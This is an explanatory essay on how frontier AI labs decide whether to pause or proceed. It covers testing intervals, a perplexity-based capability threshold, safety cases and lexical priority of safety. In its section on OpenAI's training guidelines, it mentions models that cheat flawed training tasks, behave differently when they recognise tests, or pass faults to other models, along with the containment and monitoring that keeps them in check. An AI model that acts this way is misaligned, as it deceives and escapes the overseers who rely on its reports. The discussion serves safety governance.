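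The invented lab also needs time to build its safeguard, which takes eight weeks. Suppose a model falls just short of triggering the alarm in one test, and the next test is six months later. At the normal pace of progress, the lab would then have nearly four months before the model reached the threshold, which is enough time. At double that pace, the model would have crossed the threshold about a month before the second test. Testing every three months would leave the lab just over eight weeks at the doubled pace, with almost no room for delay.

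Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in 2024, arguing that specific methods go out of date and that researchers could not yet predict how large a margin should be. That is a fair description of the science, but without a number, a company has to judge each time how close is too close. The same revision required a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of improvements made after the main training. The compute trigger usefully adjusted to the pace of growth, since effective compute would rise fourfold in about seven and a half months at the normal pace and in under four months at double that pace.

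The current RSP again ties reporting to the calendar. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the information in it can be up to 30 days old at publication. Just before the next report, readers could therefore be relying on information that is seven months old. To reduce this gap, Anthropic promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. This depends on someone noticing the greater risk between reports.

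Google DeepMind ties its full assessments to the first external release of a new model and runs lighter checks after later rounds of training. It may test more often, or move its alert thresholds, if fast progress makes its safety margin too small. But the company is free to decide whether to do this, and it would be deciding when frequent testing is most disruptive.

### A shared threshold based on perplexity

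If one company's thresholds are hard to measure and easy to reword, an obvious response is to find a number all companies can use. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist argued for it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

Perplexity depends on the probability a model gives to each piece of text that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

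exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

A model that always gives the right continuation a one-in-four probability has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.7.

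On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* made the measure part of a proposal for shared limits. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, suggested that AI companies agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing, so perplexity would be only part of the test.

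Perplexity has an advantage over a cap on computing power. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A cap would not account for those gains, while perplexity reflects the ones made in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text.

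Perplexity misses most of what happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from later training and from models that reason at length. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score could have allowed all of that progress. Such a limit would also give a company a reason to move its effort into later training, where gains would not show up in the score. Companies also split text into pieces differently and train on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare.

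*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. For example, two models might each answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a 90% probability on six questions and 40% on the other four, so it gets six right. The second gives the right answer 90% on nine questions but only 0.1% on the tenth, so it gets nine right. Yet the second model's perplexity is about 2.2, against 1.5 for the first, because a confident mistake raises perplexity so much.

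The larger objection is that OpenAI named no limit. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify the level of the first threshold, who would check compliance or the penalty for a breach. In a commentary on the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

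The measure is still useful, since companies have to agree on a scale before they can agree on a point along it, and OpenAI helped competitors by publishing its scores. But the proposal is unfinished as a pause-or-proceed rule, because the range of 0.68 to 0.7 is a forecast of new abilities and no company has promised to stop there.

### The invented case

What the invented lab must do, with its test result unclear and its safeguard unfinished, depends on whose rule it has adopted.

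| Rule | What the lab does on 1 March |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High level | Starts the run, with strong security. If it finds that the current model has crossed, it cannot release that model without adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical level | Can start the run while the finding is open, with extra safeguards if it forecasts a crossing. Halts development if it finds that the model has crossed |
| Google DeepMind, Critical level for misuse | Starts the run if security is adequate, whether or not the model has crossed |
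| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Strongly considers a pause but need not order one, unless it has strong evidence that its competitors have the risk contained |
| Anthropic, 2024 version | Waits until 26 April, at a cost of $400 million, unless better evidence shows that the model is well short of the threshold |

Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead would not apply here, because the rival is ten weeks from release. Anthropic's promise to match competitors with strong safeguards applies only to models that have crossed the automated-research threshold. For any other threshold, the lab would have only the general promise to consider a pause.

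The lab must stop development if it formally finds that a model has crossed the Critical threshold, but it can continue while it investigates. If stopping costs $50 million a week, the lab has good reason to commission one more study before reaching a conclusion, and each study might be worth doing on its merits. The lab could remove that incentive by setting a deadline in advance, after which it would treat an unresolved result as a crossing. For example, if a two-week deadline ended on 15 March, the lab would have to stop that day unless it had shown that the model was below the threshold.

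## Safety cases as a condition for going ahead

A deadline of that kind puts the burden of proof on the lab only once its time for further study runs out, while a safety case does so from the start. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A lab that makes one a condition for going ahead may not train, use or release a model until someone with authority accepts the argument.

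Safety cases come from older industries. Britain formally introduced them for nuclear power in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and they later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Evidence from 2014 suggests that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case with its argument laid out as a diagram in the same standard notation.

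### Claim, argument, evidence and context

The claim in a safety case is the conclusion the reader has to accept, such as "releasing this model to paying customers creates an acceptably low risk of severe harm". The context specifies what the claim applies to, including the model version, its users and the safeguards in force. If the company later connects the model to new tools, the old safety case no longer covers it. The evidence consists of test results, records and expert findings, and the argument explains why they support the claim.

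Authors can easily leave out the argument that links a safety case's evidence to its claims. Feakins and colleagues point to a published example for AI in which the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests on evidence with no reasoning in between. A test score shows only that a model failed certain tasks, so the author still has to explain why a model that fails them could not carry out a real attack.

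Many arguments that an AI model is safe take one of two forms. In an inability argument, the company claims that the model could not cause a given harm even if nobody tried to stop it. In a control argument, the company accepts that the model might be able to cause the harm but claims that safeguards would prevent it. Once models score near the maximum on tests of dangerous capabilities, inability arguments become hard to make and companies have to rely on control arguments.

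*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) illustrates the difference with a worked example about a company named RobotCorp. RobotCorp's safety case builds on an earlier one from Google DeepMind, which relied on an inability argument. Many of the objections the paper lists would defeat a case that relied on inability alone, but they weaken RobotCorp's case less because it also relies on oversight and other safeguards.

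### No accepted argument, no permission

On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, and they could not. A safety-case rule would have required their managers to show that the booster joints would seal at about 29°F. The managers had no launch data from below 53°F, so they could not have shown this and would have had to postpone the launch. Under the same rule, an inconclusive test gives an AI company a reason to wait, because its argument for safety is missing evidence.

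The rule does not specify how safe is safe enough, or who judges whether the argument succeeds. A company could set a standard so low and choose reviewers so lenient that it never rejected a safety case.

### Approval at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind requires a safety case when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. For its lower Tracked levels, it requires only an assessment of residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards.

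Staff first build a set of safeguards and test how robust they are. They then estimate the residual risk, considering factors such as how widely the company will release the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones. They improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment as needed, then add the safety case. The "appropriate governance function" reviews all of this and must find the residual risk acceptable before deployment can begin. If monitoring or an incident later leads to a material change in the case, the same body reviews it again.

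The requirement depends on the kind of danger and on what the company plans to do with the model.

| Planned use | Safety case needed at a Critical level for misuse? | Safety case needed at a Critical level for automated research? |
|---|---|---|
| External release | Yes | Yes |
| High-risk internal use | No | Yes |
| Other internal use | No | No |
| Further training | No | No |

High-risk internal use includes building the company's security infrastructure and automating AI research. The company may skip its full capability assessment for a small external trial with trusted testers if the governance body accepts the risk. It still expects a safety case for a model at a Critical level.

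The governance body has to accept a claim about how much the planned deployment would increase the likelihood of harm, which is narrower than the claim that the model is safe. For misuse, a company may argue that the added risk is small because a competitor's public model has the same abilities and weaker safeguards. That reasoning can be correct for each company taken alone, but if several companies cite one another's models, the total risk can grow even though every safety case passes. Google DeepMind leaves competitors' models off its list of factors for automated research.

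### OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement-learning runs

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 apply to a stage that Google DeepMind exempts. OpenAI hopes that the documentation it wants before each run continues will eventually qualify as a safety case. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

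卜淑情 writes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the document must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment, the team must deal with flawed training tasks that would let a model earn high scores by cheating, and track whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. For containment, it must protect the sandboxes and the research systems that run them, and keep tamper-proof records of the agents' actions. Monitoring must reliably catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and a run pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time.

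A safety case for a training run has to predict the behaviour of a model that does not exist yet. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs and evaluations to study how models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Smaller runs provide useful evidence, but they may not reveal an ability that appears only at full scale.

Once the document is ready, another employee writes a dissenting report. This employee looks for flaws in the case and assesses the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to several senior leaders, each of whom can veto the run. The proposal adds that internal oversight bodies, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, can see the case, and that auditors should have enough access to check whether it is sound.

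A dissenting report makes objecting part of someone's job. At Thiokol, Boisjoly and Thompson had to interrupt a discussion that their managers wanted to finish. Under OpenAI's guidelines, someone must argue against a run before it goes to the leaders. A manager who is keen on the run could still choose a mild critic to write the report, and a team can reply to an objection without resolving it.

A case can also fail after the leaders have approved it. If staff discover a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, the company must immediately activate a plan to pause every affected run. Staff do not first have to prove that the problem makes the run unsafe.

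Pausing does not undo what a misaligned model has already done. The model may have written training data for other models or graded their answers, and those models could then pick up its faults. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI therefore wants to be able to trace all such uses and remove their effects where necessary. By late September, OpenAI had begun applying its training safety guidelines and expected to keep changing them.

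### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports contain much of what a safety case would. They describe what the company's models can do, how those abilities could lead to severe harm and which safeguards are in use, and they assess the overall risk. But a safety case comes before a decision and can block it, while a Risk Report explains to the public why Anthropic thinks its decisions are justified. The reports appear every three to six months, so Anthropic can release a model between them.

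If Anthropic had needed METR to accept a safety case on automated research, METR's objection to the February 2026 report would have held up Anthropic's work. Instead, Anthropic could continue and improve its argument in a later report.

Publication is an advantage because METR's criticism gave outsiders a specific weakness to ask about. Google DeepMind promises less, saying only that it "aims" to share relevant information with governments if a model at a Critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

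### Why a case can be weaker than its parts

A safety case usually needs several claims to be true at once. Suppose a case rests on five independent claims, and its author is 95% confident in each. The chance that all five are true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77.

If a safety case depends on five independent claims and its author is 95% confident in each, there is nearly a 1 in 4 chance that at least one is wrong. To be 95% confident in the whole case, the author would need about 99% confidence in each claim. With twenty claims at 95%, confidence in the whole case falls to 36%.

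Real claims are rarely independent. If five claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the probability that all five are true can be anywhere from 75% to 95%. It is 95% if the claims are always all true or all false together, and 75% if no more than one can be false at once.

The main danger with backup safeguards is that they fail together. Suppose either of two safeguards would be enough to prevent harm, and each fails 5% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail only 0.25% of the time. But if a single trick defeats both 2% of the time, and those failures are included in each safeguard's 5%, then both fail about 2.1% of the time, more than eight times as often. A safety case that multiplies the two failure rates needs an argument for why no such trick exists.

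Doubt about the argument can also outweigh the risk that the argument calculates. Say the invented lab writes a case with five claims, concluding that the chance of severe harm is 1 in 10,000. If any claim is wrong, the chance is really 1 in 100. The overall chance is then

0.774 × 1/10,000 + 0.226 × 1/100 ≈ 0.0023,

or about 1 in 430. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the case is wrong.

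The RobotCorp example has a weakness of this kind. Its main claim sets a target of 1 in 10,000, but according to its list of open objections, nobody has derived the number or assessed how confident readers should be that the company meets it.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct inside the aircraft. Between 2001 and 2005, a Ministry of Defence project team and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod fleet to find dangers like this one.

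Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The people who worked on it widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for some thirty years, so they treated the case as paperwork to document what they already believed. BAE Systems presented its part of the work as complete when it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

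Haddon-Cave found that the independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, had failed to read BAE's reports properly and had supported the sign-off anyway.

NASA's managers had also taken past flights as evidence of safety, but the Nimrod failure is more troubling for a safety-case rule. Thiokol's managers reversed the burden of proof, whereas on the Nimrod it formally lay, as it should, with the people who said the aircraft was safe. This made no difference, because the people who had to check their argument already believed the conclusion. An AI company could make the same mistake if its last several models caused no catastrophe, particularly if the reviewers of a safety case helped to plan the launch.

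### The objections of safety engineers

Safety engineers call this kind of failure "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, warn that AI companies could fail in the same way. They support safety cases, but they think AI researchers have adopted the term without following enough of the method.

Their main complaint is that safety cases for AI start too late. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because its engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and the tests at the end are only part of the evidence. AI developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because they have looked for problems and found none. That argument is weak if the model may recognise tests and behave differently in them.

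AI companies also lack standards to work from. The operator of a British offshore oil platform writes its safety case under regulations that date from 1992, whereas an AI company largely chooses for itself which hazards to include and how much risk to accept. Feakins and colleagues argue that if the methods that made safety cases useful in other industries do not carry over to AI, the record of safety cases in those industries is no reason to trust them for AI.

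OpenAI's guidelines partly address the complaint about timing, since they apply during training and cover the design of training tasks. But they begin with reinforcement learning, after the model has acquired much of its knowledge. Feakins and colleagues would still object, because they oppose making a separate safety case for each stage when choices at one stage affect the dangers at the next.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has raised a different objection. He thinks that writing safety cases makes people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. People who have to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for support and stop when they have enough. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is itself a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development.

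### The case for writing them anyway

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) is an early argument for safety cases, based on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Buhl and colleagues count training and fine-tuning as development, so their proposal also applies before release.

A company without a safety case still judges whether it is safe to go ahead, but its reasoning is hidden. Haddon-Cave could trace the Nimrod errors in detail partly because people had written them down. The review recommended making safety cases shorter and easier to understand rather than abolishing them, and proposed renaming them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong.

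In AI, "risk case" has come to mean a separate document arguing that a system is dangerous, for reviewers to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. This history gives little evidence about whether a second, opposing document would help. OpenAI's dissenting report is close to such a document, and it addresses the main weakness of the Nimrod safety case, which was that nobody involved seriously tried to show that the aircraft was unsafe.

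Later work includes the objections in the safety case itself. The RobotCorp example has a table of "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false, with a rating of how serious each one is. One open defeater, rated high, is that continued use of AI agents may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways. According to the table, no further evidence or better argument can resolve it. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have also produced outlines of inability and control arguments that companies can adapt.

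Safety cases for AI are still at an early stage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether they suit a technology that changes so quickly. It also warns that they cannot rule out unknown risks, and so may create a false sense of safety about unpredictable failures with severe effects. Because of these unknown risks, it makes sense to keep monitoring a model after approval and to pause when new facts undermine the case. They are a poor reason to go ahead without a safety case, since they would be there anyway.

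### The invented case

On 1 March, the invented lab cannot make an inability argument, because its tests cannot rule out that the current model has crossed the threshold. It also cannot complete a control argument, because the safeguard is unfinished. It could still argue that the risk is acceptable without the safeguard, but whether this succeeds depends on how much risk the lab will accept and which estimate it uses.

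| Highest acceptable chance of severe harm | Central estimate (1 in 1,000) | Upper estimate (1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Start | Start, with no margin |
| 1 in 1,000 | Start, with no margin | Wait |
| 1 in 10,000 | Wait | Wait |

If the lab has written only that the risk must be "acceptable", a leader who wants the run can set the limit at 1 in 1,000 and use the central estimate. The dissenting report would show that the evidence is also compatible with a risk ten times as high. To prevent this, the lab has to choose both the limit and which estimate to use before it knows what it would have to give up to follow them.

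Another standard, from British safety regulation, requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". The company responsible must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For the lab, waiting costs $400 million. Suppose severe harm would cost $300 billion and the safeguard would remove the whole risk. Waiting is then worth $300 million on the central estimate of the risk and $3 billion on the upper one. On the central estimate, an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would let the lab start. The British standard would make it wait on either estimate, since $400 million is not grossly more than $300 million.

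Finishing the safeguard on 26 April might not be enough for the lab to go ahead. To meet a limit of 1 in 10,000, the safeguard would have to remove 90% of the risk on the central estimate and 99% on the upper estimate, and the lab would need evidence that it did. If the eight weeks cover only building the safeguard, the lab might still be testing it when the rival releases its model on 10 May.

The lab would face these questions on 1 March only if its rule covered the start of the run. Google DeepMind's framework requires no safety case for further training, and Anthropic's policy would let the lab explain its decision in the next Risk Report. OpenAI's guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, so the lab could begin pretraining on 1 March and write its case during the run. The lab would then have used weeks of computing before its leaders reviewed the case.

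## Giving safety strict priority over other aims

Whoever reviews a safety case still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A company might hope to avoid that decision by giving safety strict priority, so that no profit, scientific benefit or lead over a rival could justify any extra danger. Philosophers call this lexical priority, after dictionary order, in which second letters matter only when the first letters match. John Rawls used the term in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he put basic liberties before economic gains, so a society may not give up some of its liberty to become richer.

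As a pause-or-proceed rule, lexical priority means choosing the safest option and letting other aims decide only between options that are equally safe. If r is an option's chance of causing severe harm and b is the value of everything else about it, option A beats option B when

r(A) < r(B), or when r(A) = r(B) and b(A) > b(B).

### Why the pure rule forbids almost everything

If safety has strict priority, other aims count only when two options carry exactly the same risk, which almost never happens. A lab would have to reject a model that could cure a common disease at a risk of 1 in a million if a useless model carried a risk of 0.99 in a million. It would have to reject the useless model too, because building neither would be safer still.

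No amount of care reduces the risk to zero. A nuclear plant always has some chance of a radiological spill, as Feakins and colleagues point out, so the people involved have to decide how much risk they will tolerate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), likewise accepts that the risks of AI can become very small but never "precisely zero".

Giving safety strict priority would keep a lab testing for as long as testing reduced the risk at all. Suppose the risk of severe harm starts at 1 in 1,000 and each week of testing and repairs halves it. After ten weeks it is about 1 in a million, and an eleventh week would remove about 1 in 2 million. If severe harm would cost $400 billion, the eleventh week prevents about $200,000 in expected harm. The rule requires that week even if it costs $50 million, and it requires every week after that because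 each one still lowers the risk slightly.

The rule can instead favour proceeding if the lab also counts dangers that its models might prevent. Amodei expects AI to be among the best defences against other AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously. On that view, stopping has risks too, and a lab that gave safety strict priority might have to build faster. Its decision would then depend on tiny differences between the risks of stopping and the risks of building, which nobody can estimate precisely.

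### The philosophical problem

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) raised the problem for moral theories that forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. In its example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person needs to know whether the skier is doing this on purpose, but can only guess.

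Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extended the problem to every theory that gives one reason strict priority over another. If an act might violate the higher reason, a defender of strict priority has three possible answers:

- **Zero tolerance:** any chance of a violation rules the act out. But almost any act has some chance of breaking a forgotten promise, so an absolute duty to keep promises would make almost every act wrong.
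- **Maximal tolerance:** only certainty rules the act out. Since almost nothing is certain, the priority would almost never apply.
- **A threshold:** the act is ruled out once the chance passes a set level. Below that level, large enough benefits can justify it.

A risk threshold can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. A lab with a limit of 10 in 10,000 might consider two unrelated training runs, each with a risk of 9 in 10,000. Each run is acceptable whether or not the other goes ahead, but together they carry a risk of about 18 in 10,000, which is over the limit. Huemer thinks this violates the plausible principle that two right acts do not add up to a wrong one.

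### Replies to the problem

One reply applies the strict ban only to what people intend. A pilot who doesn't know whether a bomb will kill civilians can still be fairly sure of not intending to kill them. Huemer answers that people can be mistaken about their own intentions, and that someone who deliberately harms a person may still be unsure whether that person is innocent. The reply has little use for AI, because a ban on intended harm would not cover a company that causes a catastrophe by accident.

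Another reply is to apply the threshold to a whole series of acts. Huemer tests this on criminal trials. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the threshold, they will almost certainly convict some innocent people over millions of trials, so applying the threshold to the whole series would rule out nearly any justice system. This objection is weaker for an AI company, which makes only a few very dangerous decisions a year. It could set an annual risk limit of 10 in 10,000 and approve about ten decisions at 1 in 10,000 each. If faster research led to more such decisions, the company would have to make each one safer or put some off.

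The threshold could instead limit the risk to any one person. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by destroying a city chosen at random from ten, each with a million innocent inhabitants. Under a limit of 10% per person, the soldier may not shoot the man but may destroy the city.

Some philosophers still defend strict priority. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that strict-priority theories can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* uses strict priority to make sense of precaution against severe environmental harm, such as catastrophic climate change.

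Huemer would give up strict priority. If avoiding a certain violation has a large but finite weight W, then avoiding a chance p of one has weight p × W. A large enough benefit can then outweigh safety, even if W is enormous. This removes the paradox, but the company has to defend a value for W. In the earlier example, the invented lab's choice was close to break-even with severe harm valued at $400 billion. At $4 trillion, the same calculation would favour waiting by a factor of ten.

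### A ceiling on risk

The most direct way to make strict priority workable is to set a ceiling on risk. The company may not proceed if the risk is above the ceiling, whatever the benefits, but weighs safety against other aims in the usual way if the risk is below it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) had this form. In it, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels", but what counted as "acceptable" was a judgement because the policy set no number.

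A usable ceiling on risk has to specify which harm it covers, over what period, and whether it applies to the company's best estimate or a cautious one. *International AI Safety Report 2025* finds that companies lack clear methods for defining acceptable risk and for linking their models' capabilities to it. Most use capability thresholds instead, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. A capability threshold can show that a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, but it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable once they are in place.

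Older industries could adjust their safety standards as accidents happened. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that this may not work for AI, since some harms could be irreversible or global, leaving companies no chance to learn from them. An AI company that promises to stay below a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe therefore cannot check that number against a record of past catastrophes. The number is still useful because critics can ask how the company arrived at it and notice if the company raises it.

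### As low as reasonably practicable

The British standard that risks be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) reduces the need for a single number. In 1949, in a case about a miner killed by an underground collapse, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must compare a risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may leave the risk in place only if that burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

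A company that follows ALARP must keep looking for improvements even after it meets a target. But on its own the standard could permit a very dangerous activity if every further safeguard was expensive enough. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore combines it with upper limits on risk. In guidance from 2001, it treated a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year as normally unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Risks between those levels have to meet the ALARP standard.

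Limits on the risk to each person do not work well for catastrophes, for the reason Huemer's soldier illustrates. If an AI disaster that would kill 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this year, each person's risk is only 1 in 100,000, which is within the range that ALARP governs. Under its separate guideline for large accidents, the regulator would tolerate at most a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of a single event killing at least 50 people. An AI company's ceiling should likewise apply to the risk of the event, not the risk to each person.

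ALARP's result also depends on how a company divides up its safeguards. If severe harm is valued at $300 billion, the invented lab's whole safeguard costs $400 million for a benefit of $300 million, so the lab has to wait. But if the first two weeks of work would remove 70% of the risk, they would bring a benefit of $210 million for $100 million. The other six weeks would cost $300 million for a benefit of $90 million. A manager could call a cost more than three times the benefit grossly disproportionate and start the run on 15 March with a partial safeguard. Someone has to decide what counts as grossly disproportionate and whether the lab may judge the safeguard in pieces.

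### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

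The clause resembles strict priority because it makes no exception for lost profits. If two leading labs both followed it, the one behind would join the one ahead and their race would end. But OpenAI would judge whether the rival was safety-conscious, and a company that wanted to keep competing could always find fault with its rival's safety work. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to stop when its own model is dangerous and no suitable rival is close. Elsewhere, the Charter says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective.

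OpenAI's November 2026 statement goes further. According to Constantin, Altman and Brockman write in it that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than let people lose control of the future by building it. Taken literally, this means no benefit from superintelligence could make up for losing control.

The sentence compares two certain outcomes, but OpenAI will have to decide whether to proceed when losing control is only a possibility. Refusing to accept any risk would mean never building superintelligence, while refusing only certain disaster would allow building it at any lower risk. OpenAI evidently intends something in between, since *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it imperative to continue building smarter AI. The statement doesn't give a probability at which OpenAI would stop, and its proposed limits on capability don't yet provide one.

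OpenAI's general principles treat safety as one important aim among several. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promises to err on the side of caution under uncertainty and to relax constraints as evidence improves. He can also imagine periods when OpenAI would have to trade some user empowerment for more resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand the risks of AI. Such trades might favour safety, but they still involve weighing it against other aims, which a strict order of priorities would rule out.

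Anthropic's current rule is closer to cost-benefit analysis than to strict priority. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls reducing the risks from its models "a top priority", and requires each Risk Report to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This implies some limit on acceptable risk, but Amodei doesn't say how doubtful Anthropic would have to become before it stopped.

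### The argument from competition

Anthropic gave up its earlier ceiling mainly because it has competitors. The third version of the RSP argues that the danger to society depends on what every frontier developer does. If one paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, the world could end up less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

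Whether the argument succeeds depends on how rivals respond. Suppose a careful lab contributes 5 in 1,000 to the chance of a catastrophe and its rivals contribute 15, for a total of 20. If the lab stops, its contribution disappears, but its rivals may become more dangerous without its research and example. Stopping increases the total risk if the rivals' share rises to 22, but reduces it if their share rises only to 17. Nobody can measure these quantities well, and they depend on how long the lab stops.

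The argument is therefore much stronger against a pause of years than against a delay of weeks. An eight-week delay is unlikely to leave a leading lab unable to do safety research. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) was mainly concerned with long pauses. He led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy and saw no plausible way to protect the company's models against state-backed attackers within about two years, except by pausing development, "potentially for years", or restricting it about as severely.

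A pause might also persuade governments and other companies to act. According to GovAI's review of the change, a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the risks were serious. Karnofsky fears people would see it as a false alarm. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological and chemical misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. When it announced the third version, Anthropic (2026) said this "zone of ambiguity" had weakened its case for industry-wide action. Karnofsky still accepts that pausing alone to warn others could someday be the best option.

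### Every developer can say the same

Almost any company can believe that it is more careful than its rivals. If each company refuses to stop alone for that reason, none will stop, even if all would prefer a slower race. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how this happens when one company cuts its safety testing to release a model sooner and the others cut theirs to keep up. They end up in about the same relative positions, but all have invested less in safety than they wanted to.

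*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models such a race among three companies. It borrows figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which going at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40%. These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts, but they show how much shared limits could reduce the risk if the danger is anywhere near that high.

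Anthropic agrees that the problem calls for rules that bind everyone. GovAI replies that, by this logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic objects that Anthropic treats political will as fixed when its leaders could help create it by saying publicly that a pause is possible and desirable. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's policy change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

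The argument is also the same whether the danger is small or large, so a company can use it to continue at a risk of 1 in 1,000 and again at 1 in 10. When METR first proposed policies like the RSP, it suggested an escape clause that made the argument harder to use. A company that continued because of its rivals would first have to try other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its staff, board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this wording was too strong, because it assumed that tests would show clearly when the danger had arrived.

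### Absolute and marginal risk

A company that takes competition into account when deciding whether to proceed can judge itself by absolute risk, which is all the risk its models pose, or by marginal risk, which is only what they add to the risk from other companies' models. Google DeepMind's framework allows marginal-risk arguments about misuse. One reason to allow them is that blocking a model protects hardly anyone if people can download another with the same abilities.

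Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases in risk can compound. If each new model adds 10% to the existing risk, a company can call each step small, but after ten steps the risk is 2.6 times as high. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that absolute risk could rise this way across the industry undetected. It adds that companies measure marginal risk against different baselines, including human performance.

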